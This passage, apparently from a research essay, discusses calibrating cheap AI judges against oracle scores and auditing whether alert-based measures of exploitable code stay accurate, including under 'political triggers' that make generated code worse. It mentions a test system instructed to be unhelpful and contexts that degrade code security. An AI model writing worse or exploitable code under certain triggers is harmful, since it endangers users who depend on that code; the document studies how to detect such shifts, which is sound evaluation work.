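Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a method that doesn't require a collection of past experiments. They score answers with a cheap judge and also score a small sample with a more trusted source, the oracle. They use this sample to learn a rule that converts judge scores into expected oracle scores, and the rule can also account for features such as answer length. They then collect a few more oracle scores for each new system and test whether the rule's average error is zero. If it isn't, they either recalibrate or decline to report the system's absolute quality.

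They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five AI systems, including one instructed to be unhelpful. With oracle scores for 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time and cost one-fourteenth as much as scoring every answer with the oracle. The 95% intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value, but the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The audit also flagged the unhelpful system, whose oracle scores averaged 0.31 lower than the rule predicted.

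The oracle was another AI model, GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can replace an expensive one, but not that either tracks harm. For code, working exploits would make a better oracle, and the rule could use each alert's type as an input.

In the paradox example, a rule learned from the baseline programs would give flagged programs a 20% chance of being exploitable and unflagged ones a 5.7% chance. For the test condition, the rule predicts that 8.6% of programs are exploitable, a small improvement on the baseline's 10%. The true figure is 14%, so the predictions are too low by 5.4 points on average. An audit with enough exploit results would detect this error and show that the context had made the code worse.

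With 250 exploit results and a scorer like the one in the earlier examples, the audit has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it would miss a four-point error about half the time. Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that the rule is accurate enough to measure a small effect. It is safer to add the estimated error to the result, as prediction-powered inference does, even when that error is not statistically significant.

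For political triggers, Landesberg and Narayan's method has an important advantage over Schultzberg's because it checks the new condition directly and doesn't depend on that condition resembling earlier ones. However, it requires a new set of exploit tests for every trigger.

Even an organization with a well-validated analyzer needs to keep running some of these tests. If it relies on alerts alone, it won't have the data to detect a change in how alerts relate to harm. Schultzberg simulated a company that skipped user experiments whenever the offline score was high enough. Eventually, high scores stopped predicting benefits. Monitoring the experiments that the company still ran detected this shift in only 1.7% of simulations. Running experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted without one detected it in 96%.
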